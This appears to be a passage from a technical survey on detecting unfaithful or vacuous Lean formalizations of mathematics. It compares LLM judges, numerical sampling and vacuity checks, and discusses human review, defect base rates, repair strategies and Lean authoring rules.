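### Combined checks against single judges

Mei and Douglas combined two language-model checks, numerical sampling, and a vacuity check, and rejected a statement if any of them flagged it. Their main measure is the accepted-error rate, the share of accepted statements that are labelled incorrect. On one dataset, the combination accepted 105 statements, of which 5 were labelled incorrect, a rate of 4.8%.

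They used three labelled datasets. The first has 471 statements from their own project to formalize the DLMF. The second has 351 translations that Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) released with *Beyond Compilation*, a study of how faithfully models translate university mathematics. The third has 367 ProofNet statements labelled by An and colleagues. The table gives each method's accepted-error rate and, in brackets, the share of correct statements it flagged.

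| Method | DLMF project | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% (45.1%) | 1.9% (38.4%) | 9.2% (14.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% (17.6%) | 4.4% (11.4%) | 14.8% (8.0%) |
| GPT-5.5, 16 statements at a time | 22.2% (13.2%) | 5.6% (10.6%) | 19.6% (4.3%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.0% (12.1%) | 9.2% (3.3%) | 21.4% (0.6%) |
| LeanScorer, which judges each part of a statement separately | 10.8% (54.4%) | 4.0% (31.4%) | 12.6% (27.6%) |

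The combination has the lowest accepted-error rate on every dataset. It missed 1.7%, 2.8% and 6.9% of the incorrect statements, compared with 9.7%, 9.4% and 12.7% for GPT-5.5 alone. But it also flagged between 15% and 45% of the correct statements.

Part of this result follows from the method, because GPT-5.5 is one of the judges in the combination. Adding checks to a judge can only reduce the number of incorrect statements it accepts and increase the number of correct statements it flags. A fairer comparison would tune every method to flag the same share of correct statements. LeanScorer's results on the DLMF statements and ProofNet come close to this comparison. On both datasets, it flagged more correct statements than the combination did and still accepted more incorrect ones.

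The labels cause further problems. The project's own numerical or vacuity check originally found 76 of the 289 incorrect DLMF statements, which gives the combination an advantage. The Beyond Compilation labels come from another language model, GPT-5.2. Experts reviewed the roughly 94 flagged statements that GPT-5.2 had labelled correct and counted only 35 false alarms. Most of the others were faithful translations of textbook statements that were themselves wrong. The experts did not review the statements that GPT-5.2 had labelled correct and the combination had accepted, so any defects there are uncounted.

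### What the mechanical checks added

The vacuity check tests whether a trivial proof method such as `rfl` or `simp` closes the goal, and it also runs the opaque-goal test. The table shows the results on Beyond Compilation, ProofNet and RLM25. RLM25 is an unlabelled set of 621 statements from six research-level Lean projects.

| Vacuity check | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet | RLM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
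| Flags | 23 | 4 | 12 |
| Already labelled incorrect | 12 | 1 | – |
| Defects found on review | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 3 | 8 |

Of the 39 flags, 21 were false alarms. Neither Beyond Compilation nor ProofNet includes finished proofs, so the opaque-goal test did not run on them. All 27 flags on these two datasets came from trivial proof methods, and many of the false alarms were probably sound theorems with easy proofs. The 13 flags on statements already labelled incorrect aren't clear successes, because the label may refer to a different fault.

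Numerical sampling was much more precise. All 76 of its flags on Beyond Compilation were real defects, all 85 on ProofNet matched an "incorrect" label, and 8 of 12 on RLM25 were real. But it flagged only 42% of the incorrect ProofNet statements, since many theorems cannot be evaluated at sample points. It also detects only false statements, so it misses worthless statements that are true. In the case Mei and Douglas describe at length, a textbook bounds the error of every Taylor polynomial of a function using a single constant C. For the function eᶻ and the polynomial 1 + z, the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails for small nonzero z. All the language-model judges accepted the translation, which was faithful to the textbook.

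On RLM25, the language-model checks alone found 205 defects. The mechanical checks caught no additional defects and added six false alarms.

Mei and Douglas also planted 160 errors in correct DLMF statements. In 20 cases they made the hypotheses impossible to satisfy. The vacuity check and numerical sampling flagged none of these, but the back-translation judge flagged all 20. The opaque-goal test probably could not have caught these errors, because it only works on a proof that uses the contradiction, and a proof written for the original theorem would not. Another 20 planted errors involved default values at points where a function is undefined. The combination flagged 18 of these, and Opus 4.6 flagged 13.

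Every judge missed the contradiction in the Fresnel entry, which arose by accident, so these results don't show that judges are the better tool for finding them. Planted errors seem to be easier for judges to spot than natural ones. Opus 4.6 flagged 148 of the 160 planted errors (93%), but only 10 of 17 errors that had occurred naturally earlier in the project (59%). GPT-5.5's rate fell less, from 97% to 88%.

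Judges are also somewhat inconsistent. The combination flagged 12 of 40 library statements, then 15 of the same 40 after Mei and Douglas changed only the names of bound variables.

### Language models as filters and auditors

The easier of the two jobs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models was to sort real warnings from false alarms in the output of their static checkers. On 55 warnings that they had labelled by hand, Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 83.3% of the time. This is only about seven points better than keeping every warning, which would have scored 76% because 42 of the 55 were real. Gemini also threw out about one in seven of the real warnings. On the whole of ProverBench, filtering with GPT-5.2 cut the number of findings from 427 to 277, and a manual check confirmed that the filter had kept all the known real ones.

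The harder task was comparing Lean statements with their sources. The models checked 92 problems for six types of error each, for a total of 552 judgements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors (a recall of 0.87), but only 30% of its flags were right (a precision of 0.30). GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.24, which fell to 0.20 without extended reasoning. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the judgements involved a real error, and that Sonnet raised a false alarm on about a third of the rest.

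The models did worst on the category that includes contradictory premises. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at most 0.18 for this category, compared with 0.57 for wrong definitions. A model could find 90% of the errors and still have an F1 of 0.18 if only one in ten of its flags were right. The category also covers mistranslated goals and wrong connectives, so the score for contradictions alone could be higher or lower.

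Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule, which accepts a translation only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both give it at least 9 out of 10. Human reviewers confirmed 95.7% of the acceptances in each of two audits, but only 77–81% of the rejections. Gemini added little to the check, rejecting only 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

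### Human review

Researchers measure the other checks against human judgment, but human reviewers disagree with one another. In Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76–91% of cases. In one disputed case, the textbook claim was that the map x ↦ (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. The Lean statement covers only injectivity, because the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected the Lean statement and one accepted it.

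Human labels can also be wrong. *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026) re-examined 16 cases where a model had labelled a match exact and the human annotators had not. The model was right in 14. In *Lean-GAP*, mathematicians wrote that the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ in a group is the product of the inverses in the same order. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly flagged that the order should be reversed.

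Careful projects therefore combine methods. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes three rounds of corrections to ProofNet. In each round, the team read every statement, ran a prover and checked whether its proofs exploited flaws in the statements, and searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. They found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries. An and colleagues later judged 204 of 367 original ProofNet statements false or unfaithful, so the three rounds either missed many defects or applied a more lenient standard.

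Review by mathematicians is slow. Every *Lean-GAP* statement needs approval from two mathematicians, and the project has so far released 430 of its planned 1,966 exercises.

### When defects are rare

Most of these tests used collections in which 30–60% of the statements were incorrect. On ProofNet, the combined checks caught 93.1% of the incorrect statements and flagged 14.7% of the correct ones. At the same rates, in a corpus of a million statements of which 5% are incorrect, the checks would flag about 47,000 incorrect statements and 140,000 correct ones, so only about one in four flagged statements would be incorrect.

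In general, if d is the share of defective statements, r the share of defects that a check catches and f the share of sound statements it flags, then

precision = dr / (dr + (1 − d)f).

The table keeps r and f at the ProofNet values and changes d.

| Defective share (d) | Flags that are right | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (ProofNet) | 89% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 61% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 25% | 0.4% |
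| 1% | 6% | 0.1% |

As defects become rarer, the same checks accept a smaller share of defective statements, but a smaller share of their flags are right. The error rate among accepted statements therefore means little without the collection's defect rate. If 5% of statements were defective, 37% of the flags from GPT-5.5 alone would be right, and 0.7% of the statements it accepted would be defective. The extra checks would remove about 2,900 more defective statements but also flag 64,000 more sound ones.

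Zhang and colleagues observed this effect in practice. When their two judges graded an agent based on GPT-5.2, human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors. When GPT-5.2 graded the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which make far fewer mistakes, other models reviewed 54 rejections and confirmed only 4 as real errors. As translators improve, a fixed judge's rejections become less likely to be real errors.

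F1 depends on the defect rate. Three quarters of the statements in the FormalRx test set are faulty, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.857. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.858, with a recall of 99.8%. The model that Wang and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.881, with a precision of 93%. That model's precision fell to 55% on ConsistencyCheck, where about a third of the statements are faulty and the errors are natural. The lower share of faults alone would have reduced precision to about 70%, so the model was also worse at judging these statements.

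A proof of False remains reliable however rare contradictions are, because its false-alarm rate is practically zero. A large corpus should therefore go through the certifying tests first, and a judge should then check the remaining statements. People could then review only the flagged statements. In the example, reviewing 186,500 flagged statements at $6.89 each would cost about $1.3 million, compared with $6.9 million for the whole corpus. Running the combined checks would add about $300,000.

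The example treats all defects alike, and r and f come from unfaithful statements of every kind, so the checks could be considerably better or worse at finding the worthless ones.

### Discard, repair or down-weight

Discarding every flagged statement in the example would also remove 15% of the sound ones. This is usually acceptable for a training corpus, although the loss may fall mostly on unusual or difficult statements, which a judge is more likely to get wrong. In a benchmark of a few hundred problems, it can change what the benchmark measures. Zhang and colleagues kept 18 defective statements in their benchmark of 227, marked them, and repeated their main measurements without them.

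Repairing flagged statements keeps them in the dataset but can damage sound ones. Wang and colleagues' model gave the right correction in 73% of test cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 71%. At 73%, automatic repair would fix about 34,000 of the 46,600 defective statements flagged in the example. If it also damaged a quarter of the 139,900 sound statements flagged by mistake, it would damage about as many statements as it fixed.

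Xu and colleagues analyse this risk for systems that keep revising a translation until it passes every check. They prove that revision can turn a correct first draft into a wrong final output only if some check has wrongly rejected the draft. Adding a check can therefore increase the number of wrong translations that pass. Suppose a system returns a correct translation for a share c of problems and a wrong one that passed every check for a share w. A new check rejects a share f of those correct translations and misses a share m of the wrong ones. If the system sees the same sequence of drafts with and without the new check, the new share of problems with a wrong translation that passes lies between mw and w + cf. With c = 0.70, w = 0.20, f = 0.15 and m = 0.25, the range is 5% to 30.5%.

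Mei and Douglas limit the damage by rerunning all the checks after each repair, recording every correction and sending hard cases to people. This leaves a verification backlog. Of the 1,326 DLMF equations they had stated in Lean, 1,142 had complete proofs but only 641 had passed verification.

Down-weighting keeps a statement but trains on it less. If the weight were the chance that a statement is sound, flagged statements in the example would get 0.75 and the others almost 1, which would hardly change the training. Down-weighting makes more sense for trivial statements, which are correct but add little to training. AlphaProof already does this by giving lower priority to problems it repeatedly proves. A statement whose hypotheses have been proved contradictory should normally be repaired or removed. No published experiment appears to compare down-weighting, repair and removal on the same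 corpus.

### Rules for writing statements

Some errors are easier to prevent than to detect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off automatic implicit variables, a Lean feature that turns an undeclared name into a new variable. Suppose a translator wants to say that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c, but mistypes one letter:

```lean
set_option autoImplicit true in
theorem dvd_chain (a b c : ℕ) (h₁ : a ∣ b) (h₂ : d ∣ c) : a ∣ c := by
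  sorry
```

Lean adds `d` as another natural number and accepts the statement, which is now false. For example, a = b = 2, d = 1 and c = 3 satisfy the hypotheses, but 2 does not divide 3. With `autoImplicit` set to false, Lean reports an unknown name, and the translator can correct it.

They also advise against putting axioms, or theorems that end in `sorry`, in dataset files, because Lean lets later proofs cite both. With the keyword `proof_wanted`, Lean checks a statement without letting later proofs cite it. Listing a proof's axioms would also reveal that it relies on an unproved theorem, since Lean records any dependence on `sorry`.

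Datasets should name the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib they were written for, because definitions change. *Lean-GAP* also sends affected statements through human review again after each update. Its contributors rewrite every exercise in words as a self-contained theorem before formalizing it, adding any assumptions the textbook made earlier in the chapter. This step helps prevent missing hypotheses. The rules about axioms, variables and versions don't address that problem, and they would not have prevented the contradiction in the Fresnel example.

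### Does filtering improve the trained prover?

There is little evidence on how well the detection checks work. The DeepSeek-Prover experiment used graded statements, and Liang and colleagues removed short proofs, but neither selected statements by whether a check had found them vacuous, degenerate or weakened.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compares training with and without a filter, but the filter removes examples whose written reasoning doesn't match the proof, regardless of the statement's quality. With the filter, the smaller model's score on the miniF2F test problems fell from 80.7% to 79.1%, and the larger model's from 84.0% to 83.2%. The paper describes a gain, so the table's rows may be swapped. Either way, the differences are only four and two problems out of 244, small enough to be due to chance.
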